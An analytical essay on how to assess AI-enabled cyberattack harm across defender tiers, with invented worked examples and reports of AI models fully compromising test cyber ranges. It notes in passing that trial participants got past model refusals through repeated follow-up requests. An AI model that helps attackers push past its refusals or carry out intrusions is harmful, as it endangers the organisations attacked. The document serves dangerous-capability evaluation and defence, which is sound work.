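*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others, and illustrates it with phishing. SaferAI's model is also a Bayesian network, with benchmark scores as its input. Either could include the defender tier as another input that affects every later step. An assessor could then change the tier while keeping the attacker and firm size the same, although someone would still have to estimate each step for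 each tier.

SaferAI researchers, including Murray, also helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts. The open questions it lists include how detailed each model should be and how to validate and update it.

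## How can results against different defenders be combined into an estimate of harm?

An assessor can estimate the harm in each defender tier and then add the estimates together. Averaging success rates across tiers first can badly distort the result, because the organisations that are easiest to break into tend to lose the least from a break-in. In the worked example below, the staffed tier accounts for about 1% of the extra breaches due to AI but 61% of the extra harm, so the estimate depends mainly on that tier, which public tests cover least.

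### The formula

Expected yearly harm in one tier is

organisations × attempts per organisation × chance of success × loss per success,

and the total is the sum over the three tiers. "Expected" means the average over many possible versions of the same year, so the harm in any real year could be much higher or lower.

Insurers have long estimated claims in much the same way. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) explains how the standard method applies to cyber risk. An insurer groups the firms it insures by features such as industry, size and level of IT security. For each group, it multiplies the number of firms by the yearly rate of incidents per firm and by the average loss per incident. A textbook from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2001) calls the number of claims per unit of exposure the frequency, and here that unit is one organisation for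 one year.

The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a standard for measuring cyber risk, splits the incident rate into attempts and successes. This split is useful for AI because a model can help attackers try more often (volume uplift) or succeed more often (efficacy uplift). SaferAI's researchers estimate the two separately. However, FAIR rates attackers by their percentile among all attackers, so if AI made every attacker equally better, nobody's percentile would change. To capture the improvement, an assessor would have to re-estimate how well each defence resists attack.

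AI's contribution is the difference between two sums, one with the model and one without it. Both sums should describe the same year, since a comparison between 2025 and 2027 would also include everything else that changed. The sum with the model should cover everyone who uses it, including attackers who were already active.

Anterola and colleagues leave out existing attackers who start using the model in their own illustration. They assume that, without AI, large companies face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year, half of which succeed and cause $4 million in harm each. AI then adds 5,000 attempts that succeed 60% of the time, causing $12 billion in extra harm. The original 50,000 attempts keep their 50% success rate. If those attackers also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, they would add another $20 billion.

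The harm estimate also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues assume that offering it only to vetted customers would cut the extra harm from the least skilled attackers to 0.1% of its level under public access, but the extra harm from state hackers only to 9%. They give no source for these figures. A smaller reduction for state hackers is plausible, since a state can set up a front company more easily than an amateur can.

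### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They describe an economy with a million organisations.

| Tier | Organisations | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Loss per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | 800,000 | 8,000 | 10% | 20% | $50,000 |
| Monitored | 180,000 | 9,000 | 4% | 6% | $500,000 |
| Staffed | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 1.5% | $20 million |

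Attackers try one unmonitored organisation in 100 each year, one monitored organisation in 20 and one staffed organisation in ten. Without AI, the harm in the unmonitored tier is

800,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × $50,000 = $40 million.

The same calculation for the other tiers gives these results.

| Tier | Breaches without AI | Breaches with AI | Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
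| Unmonitored | 800 | 1,600 | $40 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| Monitored | 360 | 540 | $180 million | $270 million | $90 million |
| Staffed | 20 | 30 | $400 million | $600 million | $200 million |
| Total | 1,180 | 2,170 | $620 million | $950 million | $330 million |

AI adds 990 breaches. Only ten of them are at staffed organisations, but those ten cost $200 million, more than the other 980 combined. Total harm rises by half, while the average loss per breach falls from about $525,000 to $438,000 because most of the new breaches are small. Someone who tracked only the average insurance claim that year might think the problem was easing.

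### Weighting by organisations, attacks or losses

A tier weight is the share of the final estimate that an assessor gives to one tier. In the example, success rates rise by 100% in the unmonitored tier and by 50% in the other two, so the average rise depends on the weights.

| Tier | Share of organisations | Share of attempts | Share of losses without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | 80% | 42% | 6% |
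| Monitored | 18% | 47% | 29% |
| Staffed | 2% | 11% | 65% |
| Weighted average rise in success rate | 90% | 71% | 53% |

Only the last column matches the true increase in harm, which is $330 million on top of $620 million, or 53%. Weighting by organisations suits other questions, such as how much the average organisation's yearly risk has risen. Weighting by attempts gives the share of all attacks that succeed, which rises from 6.2% to 11.4%. An incident response firm could use that share to plan its staffing.

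The choice of weights also affects a popular shortcut, multiplying today's total damage by AI's percentage increase. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, uses this shortcut. It estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 20% increase would add $100 billion. The shortcut works if the percentage is an average weighted by losses. In the example, using the 90% from the first column would put AI's contribution at $558 million instead of $330 million.

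Their total doesn't measure quite the same thing as the formula either. About $100 billion of it is defence spending, which organisations pay whether or not anyone attacks them. The total also leaves out lost business, so it would miss much of the damage when an attack stops a factory. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect a gradual AI-driven increase directly. An assessor therefore can't check an estimate just by waiting to see whether total damage rises by the predicted amount.

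A worse mistake is to average each factor across the economy and then multiply the averages. The example has 19,000 attempts, of which 6.2% succeed without AI. The average loss, weighted by attempts, is about $2.4 million. Multiplying these three numbers gives $2.8 billion, four and a half times the correct $620 million. The result is too high because it combines the high success rate of attacks on small firms with the high losses of large ones.

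### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption in the example and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | AI's contribution |
|---|---|
| Original example | $330 million |
| AI doubles the success rate in every tier | $620 million |
| Success in the staffed tier stays at 1% with AI | $130 million |
| Success in the staffed tier rises to 3% with AI | $930 million |
| AI also triples attempts on the unmonitored tier | $490 million |

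An assessor who had tested a model only on an undefended range might apply the doubling measured there to every tier, which would nearly double the estimate of harm. The opposite mistake is to assume that an untested tier is safe, which would remove $200 million from the estimate.

The two rows for the staffed tier differ by $800 million, more than twice the original estimate, although total breaches rise only from 2,160 to 2,200. Measuring AI's effect by the number of victims would barely reflect this difference.

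The last row keeps the with-AI success rates from the original example. Harm in the unmonitored tier rises sixfold, from $40 million to $240 million, because there are three times as many attempts and each is twice as likely to succeed. Tripling the attempts alone would add $80 million and doubling the success rate alone would add $40 million, but together they add $200 million, so an assessor can't estimate the two effects separately and add them. With this many attempts, the unmonitored tier contributes as much extra harm as the staffed one.

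The staffed tier dominates the original example because of the numbers chosen for it. Anterola and colleagues' illustration has the opposite balance. They calculate that a publicly available model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm worldwide, about 73% of it from the two least sophisticated groups of attackers, through crimes such as phishing and email fraud. They acknowledge that this balance is a modelling choice, since they picked the inputs to add up to the $500 billion baseline. Determining which tier matters most therefore requires data on attacks and losses, not just the formula.

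### Using success rates from tests

The success rate in the formula is the chance that an attempt on a real organisation succeeds from start to finish. In many tests the model starts with initial access, so the results cover only the later part of the attack. Suppose a model given initial access succeeds in 15% of its attempts against a staffed range. If one in ten real attempts gains initial access, the rate for the formula is 1.5%. Entering 15% would raise the estimated harm for the staffed tier from $600 million to $6 billion.

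Anterola and colleagues have two figures for the chance of taking over a large company's network. AISI's undefended range gives 60%, while multiplying estimates for the individual steps gives 8.4%. They treat the sevenfold gap as an open question and use 60% in their total. Using 8.4% would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

Part of the gap arises because the step estimates include a 60% chance of getting in. Removing that step raises the 8.4% to 14%. The remaining steps use SaferAI's figures for attackers without AI, so the two results describe different attackers. The lack of defenders on the range probably explains some of the remaining gap.

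An assessor must also define an attempt the same way throughout. Suppose ten of 100 small firms have a weakness an attacker can exploit. An attacker who tries all 100 succeeds 10% of the time. A more careful attacker, perhaps using an AI model to study each firm first, attacks only the ten weak ones and succeeds every time. Each causes ten breaches. But if the assessor takes the number of attempts from crime statistics about the first attacker and the success rate from a test of the second, the formula gives 100 breaches.

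### Attackers who choose their victims

The formula treats the number of attempts in each tier as a fixed input, but attackers decide whom to attack. In FAIR, the chance that attackers act depends on the value they expect, the effort required and the risk to themselves. AI may change all three, and by different amounts in each tier.

A small shift in which organisations attackers target can greatly increase harm. In the example, an attempt made with AI causes an average of $30,000 in harm at a monitored organisation and $300,000 at a staffed one. If attackers moved 1,000 of their 19,000 attempts from the monitored tier to the staffed tier, AI's contribution would rise from $330 million to $600 million without any change in success rates. Such a shift would be a form of target uplift, which no test on a single range could reveal.

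Terrorism researchers have argued about this problem for years. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a similar formula that US authorities used to prioritise infrastructure protection. Ezell and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended this kind of analysis but acknowledged its limits. They considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of risk.

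Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers act on information that the defender doesn't have. In one of their examples, terrorists can carry out plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000.

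Suppose the terrorists can find out in advance whether Plan B will work. Four times in ten they learn that it won't, and they switch to Plan A. Light protection against both plans then saves an average of 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for heavy protection against B. A simple analysis that ignores this switching would lead to putting all the protection against B, because B looks like the better option for the terrorists.

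This objection is probably weaker for mass crime than for espionage. Thousands of criminals attack small firms every year, so past counts of attacks give a reasonable starting point for the unmonitored tier, at least until AI changes how much effort attacks take. A state that wants one company's designs may wait months until an attack is likely to work, so the average number of attempts per organisation is a poor guide to that company's risk.

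### Linked failures

Breaches often have a common cause, such as a flaw in software that many organisations use. Suppose the staffed tier's average of 20 breaches a year comes entirely from flaws of this kind, and that once every ten years, on average, attackers exploit one against 200 organisations at the same time. The expected harm is still $400 million a year, but it comes as $4 billion in about one year in ten and nothing in the other years. The formula gives the correct average but doesn't show how large the harm in a bad year would be.

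Awiszus and colleagues distinguish shared weaknesses of this kind from attacks that spread between organisations, as a computer worm does. Insurers can represent a shared weakness by letting the incident rates of many firms rise and fall together. They need a model of the connections between organisations to represent attacks that spread.

Harm that starts at a supplier needs to be calculated separately. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) divides an insurer's losses into an ordinary regime, in which customers have independent incidents, and a stressed regime, in which a cloud provider fails and all its users are affected at once. In their model, a customer's loss depends on its turnover, its reliance on the provider, the length of the outage and how soon the customer can start a backup plan.

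For a rough figure, they cite a rule from the insurance market Lloyd's that a day's interruption costs 1/365 of annual turnover. Imagine a provider with 5,000 customers that each turn over $7.3 million a year, or $20,000 a day, and rely on it for half of their cloud-based work. If none has a backup plan, a three-day outage costs

5,000 × $20,000 × 0.5 × 3 = $150 million.

If AI raised the yearly chance of such an attack from 2% to 4%, it would add only $3 million to expected harm. The customers' own defender tiers don't affect the outage, and even a backup plan may not help. When a data centre owned by the French company OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers also lost their backups because the company had stored them in the same building.

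### Rare, very large losses

The formula needs an average loss per success, but for the largest events there may be no stable average. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit more than one organisation. They found over 150 and used the number of victims as a stand-in for economic loss. In the curve they fitted, an event ten times larger is only about 5.5 times rarer.

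Each tenfold step up in loss size therefore adds about 1.8 times as much expected harm as the step below it. If this pattern continued without limit, the average loss would be infinite. The size of the economy limits losses, but the average then depends mostly on where the assessor sets that limit, and a few years of ordinary claims provide little guidance on where it should be.

Henderson and colleagues extend the curve to an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data, which they think could cost $200 billion. They expect one about every 206 years, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years across their repeated fits. Two other curves, in which extreme events become rarer more quickly, fitted the data about equally well. Some of the events in the data weren't attacks, including the 2024 outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update.

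An assessor could leave such events out of the tier averages and model them as separate scenarios. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series does this, with reports from July 2026 on AI-assisted computer worms and on attacks against the US power grid. The grid report covers a blackout that affects about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is around 10,000 times the disruption of any past cyberattack on a grid and too large to include sensibly in an average loss for the staffed tier.

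### Defenders who improve

Defenders can use the model too, so the sum with AI should include their gains. If AI helped security teams more than it helped their attackers, success in the staffed tier might fall from 1% to 0.8%. That would save $80 million and reduce the total harm AI adds in the example to $50 million. Lukosiute and colleagues say the net effect of AI on cybercrime could be beneficial, but that nobody has the data to confirm it.

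Anterola and colleagues leave defensive gains out of their main estimate, which totals $67.9 billion. They calculate that this total would fall to $43.1 billion if better defences prevented half the extra harm from the least sophisticated attackers. In their own judgement, defensive AI is most mature against those attackers.

The three tiers are too coarse to show what happens when an organisation improves its monitoring. In the example, the expected loss without AI is $50 a year for an unmonitored organisation and $20,000 for a staffed one. If a small accountancy practice hired a night-time monitoring service and joined the staffed tier, the formula would treat it as a large company and multiply its expected loss by 400.

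The number of attempts and the loss per success depend largely on an organisation's size, so the assessor should divide each tier by size before estimating the benefit of better defences. With better defences, the practice would move from "small and unmonitored" to "small and staffed", and only its chance of a breach would change much. However, dividing the tiers leaves less data for each group. Awiszus and colleagues describe the same trade-off for insurers, who want groups of similar firms that are still large enough to measure.

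### Ranges for untested tiers

If nobody has tested a model against a tier, the assessor can use a range for the model's success rate against it. For example, if the unmonitored tier has good test results and the other two have almost none, the assessor can set the low end of the range for each of those two by assuming that AI makes no difference, and the high end using expert judgement.

| Tier | Success with AI | Harm per percentage point | AI's contribution |
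|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | 15–25% | $4 million | $20–60 million |
| Monitored | 4–10% | $45 million | $0–270 million |
| Staffed | 1–3% | $400 million | $0–800 million |
| Total | | | $20 million–1.13 billion |

Test results from undefended networks don't narrow these ranges much by themselves. They suggest an upper limit, since adding a night team should not make a network easier to attack. But a limit of 25% for the staffed tier is too high to be useful, because it would allow $9.6 billion in extra harm. An assessor therefore has to ask experts for plausible limits and record their reasons.

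The total is unlikely to be at either extreme, so an assessor may prefer to draw a random value from each range many times and report the spread of the totals. The draws should be correlated, because the same model attacks all three tiers, and if it does better than expected against one, it will probably do better against the others too. If every value in a range is equally likely, the standard deviation of the total is about $240 million when the tiers vary independently and $320 million when they vary together.

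A handful of tests against a staffed network should change the estimate only a little. Actuaries handle thin data by giving new results a weight between 0 and 1, called credibility, and giving the remaining weight to an earlier estimate. In the classical version, the weight depends on how likely the data are to be close to the truth, according to a discussion of Boor's actuarial paper *The Complement of Credibility*.

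Suppose the earlier estimate for the staffed tier is 1.5%, and the assessor gives ten new full attacks a weight of 0.2. If all ten fail, the new estimate is

0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 1.2%,

and AI's total contribution is $210 million. If one of the ten succeeds, the estimate becomes 3.2% and the contribution $1.01 billion. A single lucky run therefore adds $800 million even at this low weight. Taken at face value, the ten failures would imply that AI had made staffed organisations perfectly safe, and the one success would put AI's contribution at more than $3.7 billion.

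### Finding the tier to test next

The tier most worth testing is usually the one that adds the most uncertainty to the total. To find it, an assessor can multiply the width of each tier's range by the harm per percentage point. This gives $40 million for the unmonitored tier, $270 million for the monitored tier and $800 million for the staffed tier. If the tiers vary independently, the staffed tier accounts for about 90% of the variance in the total. Murray and colleagues likewise recommend using risk models to decide which evaluations would reduce uncertainty most.

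But a test is useful only if its result could change what someone does, a point Brown and Cox make about research in general. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if AI's contribution exceeds $500 million. The assessor can vary one tier at a time and keep the others at their values in the original example.

- The unmonitored tier can raise the total to at most $350 million, so testing it again would change nothing, however cheap the test.
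- The monitored tier can raise it to $510 million, but only if its success rate is at the very top of its range.
- The staffed tier takes the total past $500 million once its success rate exceeds about 1.9%, which is near the middle of its range.

Testing the staffed tier is the best choice here. The assessor should also check whether moderately high rates in two tiers would together push the estimate over the threshold, since varying one tier at a time can miss this. If the threshold were $10 million, the developer would add safeguards even at the lowest estimate, so no further test could affect the decision.

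Measuring such low success rates directly would be slow. By the usual sample-size formula, telling a 1% success rate from a 3% one takes about 780 attacks in each group. Granting initial access greatly reduces that number. If one real attempt in ten gets in, overall success rates of 1% and 3% correspond to 10% and 30% after entry, which about 60 attacks per group can tell apart. The assessor then needs a separate estimate of how often attackers get in, and any error in that estimate changes the result by the same proportion.

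The best way to improve a harm estimate is sometimes to collect data that a cyber range can't provide, such as the loss per breach. If that loss could be anywhere from $10 million to $40 million in the staffed tier, AI's contribution in that tier ranges from $100 million to $400 million even when the success rates are known exactly. Insurance claims could narrow that estimate.

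## Which level of defence should an assessor choose?

An assessor who can afford it should test a model against several levels of defence and report each result separately. Which result matters most depends on the decision being made, because a developer checking a safety threshold needs to assume a different level of defence than an agency advising small firms does. An assessor with a small budget may have to settle for one of three simpler answers.

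### Assume weak defences

Testing against weak defences is realistic because about half of British businesses report no security monitoring, and people who misuse a released model can use it to attack any of them. Criminals can make money from these businesses without breaching a well-defended bank. Testing against weak defences also works as a screen, because a model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended copy of it. If the model fails, this cheap test therefore gives the assessor some evidence about every tier.

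The strongest models no longer fail on undefended ranges, so assessors can't use these ranges to rank them, as AISI predicted in April. Two RAND experiments suggest how quickly a test can become too easy.

AISI commissioned the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). It was a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026, in which half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, but the gains were generally too small to rule out chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

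In the second experiment in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

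The comparison can't separate the effect of using newer models from the effect of letting them act by themselves instead of advising a person. The second experiment also included no novices, so the researchers' inference that anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same results is plausible but untested. They concluded that assessments probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warned that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

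An assessor who prefers weak defences can argue that a test every leading model passes is still informative about the victims it represents. Sperisen and colleagues use the kind of test they consider nearly saturated to conclude that novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. Undefended ranges also still distinguish between cheaper models. For example, the best open-weight model AISI tested in July stalled partway through AISI's corporate range. So it makes sense to keep these ranges, but not to use them to rank the leading models.

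### Assume strong defences

If publicly available models can already break into neglected networks, the next model may add little risk there. It could add much more risk for organisations that today's attackers can't get into, which may include the power companies and banks whose failure would do the gravest harm. On this view, an assessor should spend the budget on testing models against defences that still keep attackers out.

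But strong preventive controls may not hold for long. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as its hardest range so far, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length of task models can complete would about double during the five months it takes to develop a range like Zero Energy.

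Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so success rates can't distinguish them there either, and only time and cost still do. A live security team might keep a range difficult for longer because it can adapt to the attacker, but no published test has shown this.

A more serious objection is that an attacker may be able to cause grave harm without beating strong defences. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It said that "tech on the cheap" had left UK organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses. If a regional water company has such weaknesses, a model that fails every run against a well-defended test network could still cut off a city's water, and the assessor's results would be falsely reassuring.

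The best reply is that assessors test against strong defences to learn when good security no longer gives enough protection, not to clear a model. A model beating a network with a capable team on duty would be a warning of this, and a test on a weaker network couldn't provide it. This is fair, but it justifies the test only when the model succeeds. If the model fails against a strong defender, assessors learn little about the danger to organisations with weaker defences.

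### Use a representative mix

A government comparing AI-enabled cybercrime with floods or fraud needs an estimate of total harm. That estimate has to combine results from all three defender tiers, weighted by the losses in each, because results from a weak or a strong test network alone are not enough.

An estimate of this kind can also include what AI does for defenders. Offence-only tests leave this out, as Sperisen and colleagues note, and a cyber range that stays the same from run to run can't capture it either. For example, the UK government's case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes nine government organisations that used AI models to search their own public code for weaknesses. In a month they made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, and they fixed all the critical ones.

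But nobody has good data for the weights. The British surveys are compatible with anything from 1% to 10% of businesses having a security team on duty at all hours, and the losses in each tier are even less certain. Readers can easily mistake a single total based on such guesses for a measurement. A developer that wanted a lower total could also adjust a weight that no outsider can check.

One argument for a weighted mix of tiers is that every other approach uses weights too. An assessor who tests one undefended network and draws conclusions about the whole economy has implicitly given the unmonitored tier a weight of 100%. Critics can at least dispute weights that are stated. A weighted mix seems right for estimating harm, but it doesn't help an assessor decide what to test, because someone has to measure success against each tier before the results can be combined.

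### Test several levels and report each

Separate results don't require anyone to agree on weights or on what "hardened" means, which is an advantage at the moment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that several members' thresholds mention well-protected targets, but that there is limited consensus on best practice in security. If the industry later agrees on a definition, assessors can still use old results if the levels were clearly described.

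Testing at five levels is expensive, and even finding a suitable range can be difficult. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* started with commercial training networks, but these didn't let the researchers install their own defenders, so they had to use other platforms for the defended runs. Splitting a fixed budget between five levels also leaves fewer runs for each. And five separate results don't provide an overall verdict, so a developer can quote the most flattering one.

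An assessor can reduce the cost by testing one level at a time, starting with no defences. Ten failures in ten attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 30%, but 40 failures in 40 would put it below about 9%. If that is low enough for the decision, testing can stop. If the model succeeds, the assessor next tests it against a network with a full security team. If it succeeds there too, the levels in between hardly matter. They are worth paying for only when the model beats the undefended network but fails against the team, because the assessor then needs to know which defence stopped it.

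To prevent selective quotation, the developer can publish in advance which level will govern which decision.

### Matching the level to the decision

For a capability threshold, the wording should determine the level of defence. In the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 list of members' thresholds, one of Meta's thresholds involves a corporate network with full patching and multi-factor login, so the test network should have both. Amazon's threshold, which doesn't specify a victim, is whether a moderately skilled person could use the model to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Tests on real software are therefore better evidence for it than any cyber range. If a threshold's only description of the defences is "hardened", the developer should state its interpretation before seeing the results. The Forum also advises basing threshold decisions on several evaluations,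 since one is unlikely to be conclusive.

A release decision depends on who will get the model and what safeguards it will have. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

These two kinds of release call for different tests. The public version could reach ordinary criminals, so the assessor should start with unmonitored victims and leave the model's safeguards on. Refusals may slow attackers down without stopping them. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The restricted version would be more likely to attract a capable group with a convincing cover story, so the staffed tier matters more. In both cases the assessor should also run already available models against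 the same network, because the release is responsible only for the difference in results.

The owner of a small firm mostly wants to know what to improve first. The most useful test would measure how well the firm's network resists attack now and after each added improvement. Results against a bank's defences would not help the owner choose. For example, a model might take over the network in 40% of attempts now, 15% after the firm starts patching software promptly and using multi-factor login, and 10% after it also hires a night-time monitoring service. The first step would then prevent five times as many takeovers as the second and would probably cost less.

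Nobody has published such a comparison for small firms, so official advice rests on more general evidence. In April AISI recommended regular updates, strong access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress changes the risk calculus for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Cyber Essentials allows 14 days for patching, and a firm without IT staff could probably patch within hours only through automatic updates.

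Only the assessment of national risk needs the full mix of defence levels. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally. If that is right, today's pattern of victims is a reasonable starting point for weighting the levels, though greater scale would probably shift attacks towards small firms that were not worth attacking before.

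### One result, four questions

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, a result that is useful for some of these decisions but nearly useless for others. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network's defences, which included single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated endpoint protection. The network had no security team, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. It therefore belongs in the unmonitored tier, though its preventive controls were much better than those of most firms in that tier.

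Some of those controls were weaker than the word "hardened" suggests. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The network's patches dated from before September 2026. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the patches were at least ten weeks old. If software makers released any serious fixes in that time, a company with the same patches would have broken the 14-day rule in Cyber Essentials.

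| Question | What the 12 successes support | What a further test should add |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold for attacks on hardened targets? | Yes, if strong preventive controls are enough to make a target hardened | A security team, if the threshold assumes one |
| Is the public version safe to release? | Very little, because AISI switched the safeguards off | Runs with safeguards on, and a comparison with older models |
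| What should a small firm do? | Good preventive controls may not stop an attacker who is already inside | Runs from outside the network, with and without each improvement |
| How much national harm could AI cause? | A high success rate after entry against one kind of unmonitored network | Entry rates, results for the other two tiers, and losses |

Thesis9 reports that AISI sees the results as support for OpenAI's Critical rating, specifically the condition about novel attacks on hardened targets. AISI therefore counts a target as hardened even when nobody is monitoring it. A reader who thinks "hardened" implies a security team on duty could accept all 12 successes and still say that no test has shown the model meeting that condition.

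AISI didn't test the monitored tier, but the run times hint at whether an attack could finish while a firm's analysts are away. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. If analysts leave at six and return at nine, an attacker has 15 hours on a weeknight and 63 over a weekend. An attack that began on Friday evening would typically be over by Monday morning with either model, and about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would fit into a single night. These estimates assume that attacking a real network takes no longer than attacking the range. Real networks are usually larger, and the models had a head start on the range because a configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended.

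On a staffed network, a team could notice the attack during those same 15.4 hours. The test does not show whether a team would have noticed, because nothing on the range rewarded the models for staying hidden.

### What a report should state about its defender

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state the assumptions behind their threat models, such as the tools and skills an attacker needs and which vulnerabilities are in scope. Assessors should also state their assumptions about the defender. The table lists seven facts that would let a reader place a test network in a tier and judge how hard it was to enter, with Zero Energy as an example.

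Two of the entries need more than a yes or no. A list of unpatched flaws can make a network look weaker than it is. The organisations in *When AI Leaves the Lab* found that other controls already covered some of their 407 findings. For security tools, Prinos and Brush point out that AI components in commercial EDR now act alongside the customer's own rules, and increasingly in place of them. The assessor should therefore report whether the AI component or the customer's rules blocked an attack.

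| Fact | What to state | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Date of the latest patches, any planted or known flaws, and other controls that cover them | Patches from before September 2026; no planted route |
| Login protection | Which accounts need a second factor, how administrators log in, and any preset passwords | Single sign-on; separate workstation for administrators |
| Tools and settings | Product, version and test dates; which rules block and which only record; features turned off | Automated endpoint protection on; Credential Guard off |
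| Who watches, and when | People or AI, in-house or hired, and their hours | Nobody |
| Response time | Typical and slowest time from first alert to containment | No response |
| Access granted | Starting point, any accounts or passwords, and any access given by mistake | Network access without login credentials, plus extra internal access by mistake |
| Consequence of an alert | Whether it leads to nothing, an automatic block, a lower score or removal from the network | Automated controls only; nobody removes the attacker |
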